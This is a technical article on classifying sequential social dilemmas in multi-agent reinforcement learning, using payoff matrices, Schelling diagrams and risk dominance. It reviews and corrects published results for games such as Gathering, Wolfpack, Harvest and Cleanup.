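Suppose returns in the invented game range from 0 to 40. Both gaps will have the right sign if every entry is within half a point of its true value, so ε is 0.5/40, or 0.0125. There are eight entries, one for each player in each of the four pairings. To be 95 percent sure that all eight are that accurate, the researcher needs about 18,400 episodes per pairing. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, 100 episodes are enough for a standard error of 1, and 1,600 would be enough for the 99 percent above. The bound requires more episodes because it has to hold even for the most variable returns that the range allows.

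### What the procedure found in Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents compete for apples and can tag each other out of the game for a while. Each sees only 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side, so it can't always tell where its rival is. Leibo and colleagues estimated payoff matrices for this game, and most of those that met the four conditions were prisoner's dilemmas.

Greed arises because an attacker paired with a peaceful forager can remove it and take all the apples. There is also fear, since P is higher than S. Leibo and colleagues explain that two defectors typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A cooperator facing a defector never tries to tag its rival and so never gets that time.

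As an invented example, suppose 100 apples grow in an episode and the players always pick all of them. Two peaceful players get 50 each, so R = 50. A defector that keeps a peaceful player out for 60 percent of the episode gets 60 apples alone and half of the other 40, so T = 80 and S = 20. If two defectors each keep the other out for 30 percent of the episode, each gets 30 apples alone and 20 while both are present, so P = 50.

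Greed and fear are both large in this game, but it isn't a social dilemma. Fighting only changes who gets the apples, so P equals R and T + S equals 2R. If each defector misses 5 apples while chasing and aiming, and nobody else picks them, T falls to 75 and P to 45, and all four conditions hold. This loss is plausible in Gathering because an apple starts to grow back only after someone picks it, so leaving apples unpicked reduces the total. So whether fighting creates a social dilemma depends on what the players lose by fighting as well as on what the winner takes.

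*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) also found *Gathering* to be a prisoner's dilemma, using a version in which apples return after 40 frames and tagged players after 20. Policies with different degrees of cooperation played against one another, and the results satisfied the paper's definition of a sequential prisoner's dilemma. This supports the finding for one setting of the rules but does not show how far it extends to others.

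In Wolfpack, a capture rewards every wolf within the capture radius. Joint captures earn a bonus, based on the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Leibo and colleagues found a wider mix of games here, with prisoner's dilemmas, chicken and stag hunts across the settings they tested.

The paper doesn't explain these types as it does for Gathering, but the rules allow T − R and P − S each to be positive or negative. When a lone hunter is paired with a cooperator that tends to be nearby at the capture, the lone hunter gets the joint reward without having waited for it, and T may exceed R. If the lone hunter usually reaches the prey long before its partner, it gets the smaller reward, and T may fall below R. The cooperator can lose time waiting for a partner that isn't coming, which lowers S. But it also gets a reward whenever the other wolf makes a capture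 close by, which raises S, possibly above P, the payoff when both hunt alone.

In their introduction, Leibo and colleagues report as their main result that both games have prisoner's dilemma matrices. This fairly summarizes most of the dilemmas in Gathering, but it doesn't fit their results for Wolfpack. In their discussion, they say more accurately that both games *contain* prisoner's dilemmas. Changing the capture radius or the bonus changes the rules, so "Wolfpack" names a family of Markov games that can have different types.

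The looser wording hardly weakens the paper's argument that two environments with the same kind of matrix can react differently to the same change, such as giving the agents larger neural networks. That argument requires some settings of each game to be prisoner's dilemmas, and some are. A strict test would compare only those settings. The wording does matter to anyone who wants to use Wolfpack as a ready-made prisoner's dilemma, because they would first have to measure the setting they plan to use.

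Sampling error is another reason to be cautious about the exact mix of types. Leibo and colleagues repeated the matches until the cell values converged, but they don't say how stable the values had to be to count as converged. Sampling error would not change the type of a point far from the axes, but a game classified as chicken or stag hunt close to an axis could actually be a prisoner's dilemma.

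### A grid version of the stag hunt

Gathering and Wolfpack were built without known payoff matrices. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) instead built an environment to match a known matrix, then measured whether it did.

Two agents move on a five-by-five grid that also holds a stag and two plants. If both agents are on the stag's square at once, each gets 25. An agent that reaches a plant gets 2, and one that meets the stag alone gets −1. An agent freezes after its first reward, and the episode ends when both have received one. Each agent therefore makes, in effect, a single choice, as in the matrix game. The design payoffs are R = 25, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 2.

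Yasir and colleagues made eight variants of this world by combining three two-way choices. The agents start in fixed corners or at random, the stag starts in the centre or at random, and the stag moves towards the nearest agent or in random directions. The agents learned independently using proximal policy optimisation, a method that adjusts a policy directly while limiting how much it changes in each update. Each variant had five training runs of 4 million steps.

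In five of the variants, agents learned a mixture of hunting and foraging that earned far more than foraging alone. In the other three, they learned to forage almost exclusively, and their combined reward rarely exceeded 4, the value of two plants. The stag moved at random in all three of these variants, and also in one of the five successful ones, where the agents started in fixed corners and the stag started in a random place.

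The payoff matrices cover the three foraging variants. The agents that had learned to forage served as defectors. To get cooperators, Yasir and colleagues first trained agents in a version where plants were worth nothing and every step cost 0.5, which left hunting as the only way to earn anything. These agents then trained for an equal period under the original rewards. Each matrix is an average over 5,000 episodes. Pooling the two players' returns gives:

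| Variant | R | S | T | P | R − T | P − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design payoffs | 25 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 3 |
| Fixed agents, fixed stag start | 15.3 | 0.37 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 13.3 | 1.62 |
| Random agents, fixed stag start | 10.8 | 0.52 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 8.9 | 1.39 |
| Random agents, random stag start | 8.4 | 0.38 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 6.5 | 1.54 |

All three meet the conditions and have fear without greed, so they are stag hunts. Sampling noise is too small to change this result. Returns lie between −1 and 25, so their standard deviation is at most 13. Over 5,000 episodes, the standard error is therefore at most about 0.18 for each entry and 0.26 for each gap, while the smallest gap is 1.39.

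Yasir and colleagues also report that the matrices satisfy a narrower ordering in which T is at least as large as P. But the first of the three slightly violates that ordering. This doesn't change its type under the four conditions.

The measured payoffs differ from the design mainly because the cooperators were imperfect hunters. A joint hunt yields 25 and nothing else yields more than 2, so an R of 8.4 means two cooperators caught the stag together in only about a third of their episodes, and the variant's R of 15.3 means they did so in roughly six out of ten. The cooperators also didn't always hunt. Against a forager they averaged about 0.4, which is what an agent would average by getting a plant in about half the episodes and being mauled in the other half. The measured fear is therefore about half of that in the design payoffs.

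### Whether foraging is risk-dominant

A stag hunt has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and Yasir and colleagues describe the one their agents reached, mutual foraging, as risk-dominant. Risk dominance, a standard criterion for choosing between equilibria, was introduced by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. It compares the equilibria by how much each player loses if they alone depart from it. In a two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger (Elgazzar, 2024, *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma*).

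In a symmetric stag hunt, a player who leaves mutual hunting loses R − T, and one who leaves mutual foraging loses P − S. The products are the squares of these losses, so hunting is risk-dominant when

R − T > P − S

There is an equivalent test in terms of beliefs. If the other player hunts with probability q, hunting pays more on average when q(R − T) exceeds (1 − q)(P − S). The two are equal at

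q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Hunting is risk-dominant if q* is below one half, because a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt or forage does better by hunting. In the textbook stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, q* is exactly one half, since the losses R − T and P − S are both 1.

The grid game is nowhere near the border. At the design payoffs, R − T is 23 and P − S is 3, so hunting is risk-dominant, and it pays whenever the other player hunts more than about 12 percent of the time. The measured matrices give the same answer:

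| Variant | R − T | P − S | q* | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design payoffs | 23 | 3 | 12% | Hunting |
| Fixed agents, fixed stag start | 13.3 | 1.62 | 11% | Hunting |
| Random agents, fixed stag start | 8.9 | 1.39 | 14% | Hunting |
| Random agents, random stag start | 6.5 | 1.54 | 19% | Hunting |

The label in Yasir and colleagues' study is therefore wrong by the standard criterion. They justify it by saying that foraging minimises the risk from a partner who doesn't cooperate. Foraging is safer in that its worst result is 2, while hunting's is −1. But risk dominance also counts what a forager gives up when the partner hunts, which in this game is far more than the loss that foraging avoids when the partner doesn't.

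The mistake may come from an earlier paper, *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017), where the grid game partly originates. Peysakhovich and Lerer call mutual foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium of the stag hunt, as if this held for every set of payoffs. In a footnote, they also state the threshold backwards, with hunting risk-dominant when q* is *above* one half, though they correctly say that the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one players reach from the larger range of starting beliefs. In their table version, the payoff is 2 for a joint hunt, 1 for foraging and a varying amount g for hunting alone, so foraging is risk-dominant only when g is negative.

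The correction changes how to interpret the experiment. Many models of learning and evolution lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, so if foraging were risk-dominant, the payoffs could explain why the agents ended up foraging. But hunting is risk-dominant by a wide margin, so the agents' foraging needs another explanation.

A likely explanation is that untrained agents hardly ever experience a successful hunt. They have to be on the stag's square at the same moment, and at first they move more or less at random. If the partner is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, it will be on the right one 4 percent of the time, well below the 12 percent at which hunting becomes worthwhile. An agent that reaches the stag is usually alone, so it loses a point and learns to stay away. Peysakhovich and Lerer observed something similar when they made the stag run away. Their agents never learned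 to hunt, because they were unlikely to step on it together while exploring.

Yasir and colleagues' own results fit this account. The agents kept foraging after longer training with a search over learning settings, but practice at hunting changed their behaviour, and many of their episodes still ended in a joint hunt after plants had regained their value. The most telling evidence is that a baseline with a single policy controlling both agents to maximise their combined reward did poorly in the same three variants. A single controller has no partner to distrust, so fear can't explain why it didn't hunt.

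## Payoff curves for groups of more than two

A two-player payoff matrix has four cells, and each additional player doubles that number. With five players, the matrix has 32 cells, each with a return for every player, which makes 160 numbers. The apple-harvesting game of Perolat and colleagues has twelve agents, so its matrix would have 4,096 cells and 49,152 numbers. Hughes and colleagues found the matrix unwieldy for classifying five-player games, so they used a diagram devised by the economist Thomas Schelling.

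In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) analysed either-or choices that affect other people, such as whether to wear a helmet, get vaccinated or help pay for a lighthouse. He assumed that everyone is in the same position, and that a person's payoff depends on their own choice and on how many others choose each way, but not on who those others are. A member of a group of five then faces only five situations, in which from zero to four of the others cooperate. If it also mattered who cooperated, there would be 16 situations, one for each combination of the four others' choices.

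The assumption fails when it matters who is next to whom. In one of Schelling's examples, everyone needs 100 watts to read by and has a 60-watt bulb, and a neighbour's bulb is worth half as much as one's own. In a circle with all the lights on, everyone gets 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 watts and has a reason to keep their light on. In a line, the two people at the ends get only 90 watts, so they can't read, and they switch off their lights. That leaves their neighbours with 90 watts, and the lights go out one after another.

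Agents in a grid world also have neighbours, and a cooperator that leaves the last apple in a patch achieves more if the nearest defector is far away. Experimenters can deal with this by averaging over many arrangements. In *OpenSocialJax*, for example, Guo and colleagues rotated the cooperative role among the five agents. The resulting curves show payoffs averaged over positions, which hides any differences between positions.

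### How to build the curves

Let N be the number of players, and let x be the number of a player's co-players who cooperate, so that x runs from 0 to N − 1. The diagram has two curves:

- C(x) is the average return of a cooperator when x of its co-players cooperate.
- D(x) is the average return of a defector when x of its co-players cooperate.

At each x, the curves show what one more player would earn by cooperating and by defecting if everyone else's choices stayed the same. This plot is called a Schelling diagram.

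The experimenter has to simulate N + 1 kinds of group, from all defectors to all cooperators. In a group with k cooperators, each cooperator has k − 1 cooperating co-players and each defector has k. The average return of the cooperators is therefore C(k − 1), and that of the defectors is D(k). For five players, the groups are:

| Cooperators | Defectors | Points measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | D(0) |
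| 1 | 4 | C(0) and D(1) |
| 2 | 3 | C(1) and D(2) |
| 3 | 2 | C(2) and D(3) |
| 4 | 1 | C(3) and D(4) |
| 5 | 0 | C(4) |

The six kinds of group thus give ten payoffs, instead of the 160 in the full matrix. With two players, each curve has two points: C(0) is S, C(1) is R, D(0) is P and D(1) is T. The gap between the curves is fear at the left end and greed at the right end.

With three or more players, the errors in T and S are no longer linked, because the four points at the ends of the curves come from four different kinds of group. However, C(0) and D(N − 1) each depend on a single agent per episode, because the group has only one cooperator or one defector. If the returns of five defectors are independent and equally variable, the standard error of C(0) is about 2.2 times that of D(0) for the same number of episodes. It therefore makes sense to run more episodes with a lone cooperator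 or a lone defector.

### The conditions, and an error in their indexing

Hughes and colleagues write R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) for the average returns of cooperators and defectors in a group with ℓ cooperators in total. As printed, their definition counts an N-player game as a sequential social dilemma when:

1. R_c(N) > R_d(0): mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R_c(N) > R_c(0): mutual cooperation beats being exploited by defectors.
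3. At least one of two properties holds. Fear means that R_d(i) > R_c(i) when i is sufficiently small, and greed means that R_d(i) > R_c(i) when i is sufficiently large.

The third condition wrongly compares the returns of defectors and cooperators in the same group. A player can't choose between those two returns, because cooperating adds one to the number of cooperators. If i others cooperate, the player gets R_d(i) by defecting and R_c(i + 1) by cooperating.

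With two players, a group contains both a cooperator and a defector only when i = 1. The printed greed condition then becomes T > S, when it should be T > R. T exceeds S in chicken, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, so the condition doesn't distinguish them. It can also hold where there is no dilemma. If R = 4, T = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (4 against 3, and 2 against 1), but T > S, so the game would count as having greed.

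R_c(0) is undefined because it is the average return of the cooperators in a group that has none. The sucker's payoff that the second condition needs is R_c(1), the return of a lone cooperator. The printed fear condition is undefined at i = 0 for the same reason, and Hughes and colleagues repeat the mistake in their supplement, where they give fear in the stag hunt as R_d(0) > R_c(0).

Their intention is clear all the same, because they describe the diagram as a plot of R_c(ℓ + 1) and R_d(ℓ), which is the right comparison. In terms of the two curves, the corrected conditions are:

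1. C(N − 1) > D(0).
2. C(N − 1) > C(0).
3. D(0) > C(0), which is fear, or D(N − 1) > C(N − 1), which is greed, or both.

Perolat and colleagues had already described the axis correctly in 2017 as the number of *other* players making a given choice. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues repeat the faulty indices in the definition, but they compare C(x) with D(x) when they read their own diagrams.

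The printed comparison is biased in a predictable direction. Since R_d(i) is D(i) and R_c(i) is C(i − 1), the difference between them is

D(i) − C(i − 1) = [D(i) − C(i)] + [C(i) − C(i − 1)]

The first bracket is what a player gains by defecting. The second is what a cooperator gains when one more co-player cooperates, which is not an effect of the cooperator's own choice. The second bracket is usually positive, and the printed comparison then makes defecting look better than it is. This may not matter in a large population, where one more cooperator changes little, but it can change the dilemma type in a group of five.

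### A chicken game with one cooperator

Suppose five agents play a game with these invented returns:

| Cooperating co-players, x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(x) | 1 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| C(x) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| D(x) − C(x) | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The game is a five-player version of chicken. An agent whose four co-players all defect earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so there is no fear. If at least one co-player cooperates, the agent earns 3 more by defecting than by cooperating, so there is greed. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 18, compared with 1 for mutual defection and 2 for a lone cooperator.

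Someone who used only the printed comparison would instead conclude that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because defectors earn 7 more than cooperators in every mixed group. In a group with one cooperator, for example, the cooperator earns 2 and each defector earns 9.

To find the equilibria, check whether anyone in a group with k cooperators would gain by switching. The group is in Nash equilibrium if

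C(k − 1) ≥ D(k − 1) and D(k) ≥ C(k)

The first inequality means that no cooperator gains by defecting, and the second means that no defector gains by cooperating. Only the second applies when k = 0, and only the first when k = N. In this game, one cooperator is an equilibrium because the cooperator's payoff would drop from 2 to 1 if it defected, and any of the four defectors would drop from 9 to 6 by cooperating. There is no other equilibrium of this kind, since a player gains by cooperating when no one else does, and each cooperator gains by defecting when there are two or more.

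The number of cooperators tends to rise where the C curve is above the D curve and fall where it is below. If C crosses from above D to below it, as it does here between x = 0 and x = 1, the number settles near the point where they cross.

This equilibrium requires the agents to take different roles. If they all cooperate with the same probability q, they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting when the chance that none of an agent's four co-players cooperates, (1 − q)⁴, equals 3/4. Then q is about 7 percent, and nobody cooperates in about 70 percent of episodes. Agents with the same payoff curves can therefore behave quite differently, depending on whether they can settle who cooperates.

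If C(0) falls from 2 to 0 and the other nine numbers stay the same, a lone cooperator earns 0, less than the 1 it would get by defecting. The game then has fear as well as greed, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium has no cooperators. The group's total return in equilibrium falls from 38 (one agent with 2 and four with 9) to 5. A change of 2 in C(0) is therefore enough to change the game's class, and C(0) is one of the two values estimated from only one agent's return per episode.

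### A stag hunt and the minimum viable coalition

For a stag hunt, suppose that a defector always earns 5, whatever the others do, while cooperation pays only when enough agents take part:

| Cooperating co-players, x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(x) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C(x) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| D(x) − C(x) | 5 | 3 | −1 | −7 | −13 |

There is fear, since a lone cooperator earns 0 while an agent in a group of all defectors earns 5. There is no greed, since an agent whose four partners all cooperate earns 18 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. The two equilibria are all five agents defecting and all five cooperating. Here the cooperators' payoff curve, C, starts below the defectors' curve, D, and rises above it, so the crossing is a tipping point rather than a stable number of cooperators.

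A group that is stuck at mutual defection may want to know how many agents would have to cooperate together for it to be worth their while. Schelling calls this the smallest viable coalition. It is the smallest number k of cooperators who each earn more than they would if everyone defected, even though nobody outside the coalition cooperates:

C(k − 1) > D(0)

In the stag hunt, a defector earns 5. Two cooperators earn only 2 each, but three earn 6 each, so the minimum viable coalition is three, and none of its members would gain by defecting. If three agents can agree to cooperate, the other two will join out of self-interest, because the fourth cooperator earns 12 and the fifth 18.

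When only two players cooperate, the outcome depends on who switches first. Either cooperator would gain by defecting (5 instead of 2), and any of the three defectors would gain by cooperating (6 instead of 5).

Members of a viable coalition may still gain by defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma above, where C(0) is 0, two cooperators are enough to form a viable coalition, because they earn 6 each instead of 1. But either could earn 9 by defecting, and members of any larger coalition would also gain by defecting. To keep cooperating, the agents would need an enforceable agreement or some other change in the payoffs.

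Schelling shows that the same can happen in a game with two equilibria when defectors also benefit from cooperation. Suppose D is 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and C is 0, 6, 8, 12, 18. This is still a stag hunt, with fear at the left end and no greed at the right. Two cooperators form a viable coalition, since they earn 6 each instead of 5. But either could earn 7 by leaving, and a third agent would earn 9 by staying out and only 8 by joining. A fourth agent gains by joining only if three already cooperate (12 instead of 11). The smallest viable coalition is therefore one agent short of the size that attracts others, so knowing the size of a viable coalition isn't enough to plan a switch to the better equilibrium.

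### What one more cooperator does for everyone else

An externality is an effect of one player's choice on the other players. The slopes of the payoff curves show the externality, and the gap between the curves shows a player's own incentive. Where both curves rise, one more cooperator benefits all the other players. Schelling calls an externality uniform if it has the same sign whatever the affected players choose.

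If one curve rises and the other falls, the externality is contingent, meaning that one more cooperator helps one kind of player and hurts the other. Schelling's example is a choice between two congested roads. A driver who switches roads speeds up traffic on the road they leave and slows it on the road they join.

Hughes and colleagues' conditions don't mention the slopes, but Peña and Nöldeke (2023) include them in their definition of cooperation in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*. They call a choice cooperative only if everyone does better when all choose it than when nobody does, and if one more player choosing it never lowers another's payoff and sometimes raises it. This definition is a useful test for labels based on an ability or a training setting, because a policy that looks peaceful or restrained may still leave its co-players worse off.

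Peña and Nöldeke also split the effect of a switch into private and external parts. When a group has k cooperators and one more player starts to cooperate, the group's total return changes by

[C(k) − D(k)] + k[C(k) − C(k − 1)] + (N − 1 − k)[D(k + 1) − D(k)]

The three terms are the changes in payoff for the player who switches, the existing cooperators and the remaining defectors. Take the chicken game at its equilibrium, with one cooperator. If a second agent started to cooperate, it would lose 3. The existing cooperator and the three remaining defectors would gain 4 each, or 16 together, so the total would rise by 13. The second agent doesn't switch, because its own payoff would fall.

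The group optimum is the number of cooperators at which the total return is highest. The total for a group with k cooperators is kC(k − 1) + (N − k)D(k), which gives:

| Cooperators | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 5 | 38 | 51 | 64 | 77 | 90 |
| Stag hunt (D = 5 throughout) | 25 | 20 | 19 | 28 | 53 | 90 |

Full cooperation gives the highest total payoff in both games. Each additional cooperator raises the total in chicken, but the first two lower it in the stag hunt. A group that introduced cooperation one agent at a time in the stag hunt would therefore see worse results before it saw better ones.

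Full cooperation isn't always the group optimum. For two players, the turn-taking condition rules out such cases. Its natural counterpart for N players is that the group does better when the last defector switches:

N × C(N − 1) > (N − 1) × C(N − 2) + D(N − 1)

With N = 2, this becomes 2R > S + T. The chicken game satisfies it, since 90 > 77. Hughes and colleagues' definition lacks this requirement, so it includes games in which a group does best when a few members defect.

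Vaccination may be a real example. Schelling suggests that the best number of people to vaccinate against smallpox is probably less than the whole population, because each vaccination carries a risk for the person who receives it, while the benefit to others shrinks as more people are vaccinated. The group then has to decide who may defect. It could draw lots, let people take turns, or have those who defect compensate the others.

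Peña and Nöldeke prove that when cooperation meets their definition, self-interest never produces too much of it. They consider populations in which everyone cooperates with the same probability. If that probability is stable and below 1, more cooperation would raise the average payoff.

### Curves that fit none of the three names

With two players, the only gaps between the curves are at the two ends. Larger groups also have gaps in between, and the curves can cross more than once. Schelling gives the example of a committee meeting that needs a quorum. Everyone suffers if nobody goes, but going is pointless if too few others will. Each person's attendance matters when the meeting is close to a quorum, but once plenty of others are going, a person can safely stay home.

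Suppose five agents each receive 10 if at least three of them cooperate, and nothing otherwise, and that cooperating costs 2:

| Cooperating co-players, x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C(x) | −2 | −2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D(x) − C(x) | 2 | 2 | −8 | 2 | 2 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff at both ends, so the game has fear and greed and satisfies the corrected conditions. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but so is a group with exactly three cooperators. Each of the three would lose the 10 by defecting, and each of the other two would lose 2 and gain nothing by cooperating. Three cooperators also give the highest possible total, 44, against 40 when all five cooperate. Someone who checked only the ends would call the game a prisoner's dilemma and expect no cooperation in equilibrium.

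The agents in this game need to coordinate, as in a stag hunt, because one or two cooperators achieve nothing. They also have to decide who will cooperate, as in chicken, because two of them can benefit without cooperating. Neither problem requires changing the payoffs, as a prisoner's dilemma would.

Peña and Nöldeke therefore classify games by the whole sequence of gaps. When cooperation meets their definition, a game is a prisoner's dilemma if C(x) is never above D(x) and is below it at least once. It is chicken if C starts above D and crosses it once, and a stag hunt if C starts below D and crosses it once. The quorum game is none of these, because its curves cross twice. Peña and Nöldeke call games with such a threshold teamwork dilemmas. They suggest the name "stagdrift" for the wider class of games with this crossing pattern, combining "stag hunt" with "snowdrift", another name for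 chicken.

Conversely, checking only the ends of the payoff curves can miss a dilemma. In a three-player example from Peña and Nöldeke, C is 0.5, 1, 2 and D is −0.5, 1.25, 1.5. There is no fear, since 0.5 exceeds −0.5, and no greed, since 2 exceeds 1.5. But when exactly one co-player cooperates, defecting yields 0.25 more than cooperating.

They conclude that this game is not a dilemma. If everyone cooperates with the same probability q, the expected gain from cooperating is 1 − 2.5q + 2q², which is positive for every q, so the population moves to full cooperation. But if the three players can take different roles, one cooperator and two defectors is also an equilibrium, because switching would lower the cooperator's payoff from 0.5 to −0.5 and each defector's from 1.25 to 1. The total payoff there is 3, half of what full cooperation gives. Agents that learn separately can end up in different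 roles like this, so the dip in the middle of the curves can keep them from full cooperation.

Some curves also bend in ways that make the word "cooperation" misleading. Schelling's example is daylight saving time. Life is easiest if everyone is on it and nearly as easy if nobody is, but a mixture makes it hard to arrange anything, whichever time you keep. Both curves are therefore U-shaped. If each person also prefers to match a large enough majority, there is fear at the left end and no greed at the right, so the corrected conditions would classify the choice as a stag hunt. Yet the first people to adopt daylight saving make things worse for everyone else, including each other, and one more adopter helps the others only after enough people have switched.

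## What the curves show in Harvest, Cleanup and other environments

Researchers have measured payoff curves for Harvest and Cleanup several times, using different labels and versions of the rules, and the results don't support a single dilemma type for either game. In Harvest, the studies that report fear and greed separately all found fear but disagree about greed. In Cleanup, they found greed, and whether there is also fear depends on how much a single cleaner can achieve and on what defectors earn when no one cleans.

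### Harvest

Apples in Harvest grow back faster where more are left, and not at all in a patch that agents have picked bare. Only the agent that picks an apple benefits from it, but the slower regrowth affects everyone who uses the patch. When one apple is nearby, the chance that an apple regrows in an empty spot is 0.5 percent per step in the original game by Hughes and colleagues, but only 0.1 percent in *SocialJax*.

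Hughes and colleagues measured the first curves in groups of five, where the cooperators couldn't pick apples in sparse areas. They concluded that Harvest is a social dilemma but did not say which type or report the number of episodes.

Willis and colleagues ran 225 episodes of 2,000 steps for each of the eight possible mixes of cooperators and defectors among seven players. The defectors had trained on their own rewards and the cooperators on partly shared rewards. An agent earned more by defecting however many of the others cooperated, so both greed and fear are present and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The group's total return rose with each additional cooperator, so it was highest when all seven cooperated.

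In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues got the same result with very different agents. Their version of Harvest, OpenHarvest, has apples of several colours that ripen and eventually rot. The reward for an apple depends on its colour and ripeness, and the agents have to find out how. Among copies of GPT-6-Luna with assigned roles, defectors earned more reward than cooperators no matter how many of their co-players cooperated.

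Each mix was run with only three seeds, so a lone cooperator's return comes from just three agents. Still, all five comparisons favoured defecting. If neither choice were really better and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. That figure is only a rough guide, because neighbouring comparisons share a group and so aren't fully independent.

The conflicting result comes from *SocialJax*, where Guo and colleagues ran 30 episodes on each of three seven-player maps. They found fear on all three, but an agent did better by cooperating when all its co-players cooperated, which makes Harvest a stag hunt.

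Their training results suggest why there was no greed. On the open map, groups trained on a common reward collected about 420 apples, or 60 per agent, while selfish groups collected about 67 in total. A lone defector therefore has to collect more than 60 apples to profit, nearly as many as seven selfish agents collected together, and its own harvesting depletes the map. Guo and colleagues observed that a single defector on this map badly reduced everyone else's return because it took the last apples in the patches while the cooperators held back.

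R, the reward for mutual cooperation that a defector has to beat, was lower in the version that Willis and colleagues used. They found that reward-sharing groups collected less in total than one agent could collect alone, and attributed this to the difficulty of coordinating. Part of the greed they measured may therefore come from unskilled cooperation. The maps, regrowth rates and training methods also differ, and nobody has swapped the policies between the two versions to see which difference matters.

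The other two *SocialJax* maps divide the apples between rooms. On the one with a single entrance to each room, it took more than one defector to do severe damage, because a lone defector that had emptied one room then had to find the entrance to the other. The result was still fear alone, although a lone defector ruins less of this map, which might have brought greed back.

### Cleanup

In Cleanup, apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and an agent that is cleaning can't pick apples in the orchard at the same time. If f is the polluted share of the river, an apple grows in an empty spot with probability

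g × (1 − f/f*)

at each step, and with probability zero once f reaches the threshold f*. Here g is the growth rate with a perfectly clean river. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, set g to 0.4 and f* to 0.5. In their version, as in the original, a new piece of waste appears on about half of all steps, so the cleaners have to remove more than one piece every two steps to make any progress.

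Every study that separates greed from fear reports greed. Once enough others are cleaning, an agent does better by staying in the orchard. It is harder to determine whether fear is present, because that depends on C(0) and D(0), the values at the left end of the curves.

| | One cleaner is enough | One cleaner is too few |
|---|---|---|
| **Defectors never clean** | C(0) is above zero and D(0) is zero, so no fear | Both are zero, so no fear, but also no reason to start |
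| **Defectors clean late** | Fear is possible, because the others may leave the early cleaner all the work | Fear is likely, because the early cleaner gives up apples for little effect |

The Cleanup result from Hughes and colleagues belongs in the top row, because the defectors in their groups of five couldn't clean. They report that the curves satisfy the dilemma conditions, so the motive for defecting must be greed.

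The same applies to the version by Kong and colleagues, which has four players on a small map. In it, defectors only wait for apples, and the river starts out too dirty for any to grow. One cleaner can be enough, and in one training run a single agent did all the cleaning. The curves showed only greed, which is the pattern of chicken.

Kong and colleagues state the greed condition as R_d(3) > R_c(3), which repeats the indexing error in the original definition. But their diagram plots the right pair of curves, so the error may be only in the notation.

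In the seven-player game in *SocialJax*, one cleaner is too few. Guo and colleagues observed that apples grew only if at least three cooperators were cleaning. Selfishly trained groups earned nothing. If fewer than two others cooperate, an agent therefore gets zero whether or not it cleans. If exactly two do, it gains by cleaning because apples then grow. Once enough others cooperate, it does better by leaving the cleaning to them, which is the greed that Guo and colleagues found over 30 episodes.

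The signs of the two end gaps show that this game has greed without fear, like chicken. But at the left end, the first player to clean gains nothing, unlike the first cooperator in chicken. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as in the quorum game in the previous section. In the Cleanup version, though, a player whose attempt fails loses nothing, because there are no apples to miss. This may help explain why the selfish groups stayed at zero, although they may also have failed to learn how cleaning leads to reward.

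Guo and colleagues found that the first cleaner in OpenCleanup gained by cleaning. A lone cooperator among four defectors earned more than an agent did when all five defected, and a lone defector among four cooperators earned more than an agent did when all five cooperated. These payoffs make the game chicken, though the result rests on only three lone cooperators, one per seed.

Fear is most likely in the seven-player version that Willis and colleagues tested, where the defectors clean late. Pollution falls only when at least two agents clean at the same time, and the group's total return jumped when the number of cooperators rose from one to two. A lone early cleaner can slow the build-up but not reverse it. While cleaning, it misses apples that the late cleaners are picking, so it could well get a lower return than they do.

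Willis and colleagues don't state whether this happened. They conclude that Cleanup is a social dilemma by their own test, which requires only that defecting earns more than cooperating in at least one mix of co-players, so their result fits either chicken or a prisoner's dilemma. It also shows that needing two cleaners doesn't establish fear by itself, because what defectors earn on their own matters just as much.

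All the studies found greed in Cleanup, and most found no fear, so chicken is the usual result. However, two of the versions could not have shown fear.

### How agents respond to the two types

The same procedure classified OpenHarvest and OpenCleanup as different types of game. Another experiment by Guo and colleagues gives some indication of whether agents treat them differently. A team of five language models, without assigned roles, played both games. One was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had earned the most in teams of its own copies.

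In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped, and its share of the work grew over the trials. It earned far less than with copies of itself, but the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow after the others took them. Its return fell to the other models' level, and the orchard died as early as it did in those models' own teams.

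The curves predict that an agent surrounded by defectors does best by cooperating in OpenCleanup and defecting in OpenHarvest. This team's match with those predictions is suggestive at most, because the curves came from GPT-6-Luna with assigned roles and the team included four other models.

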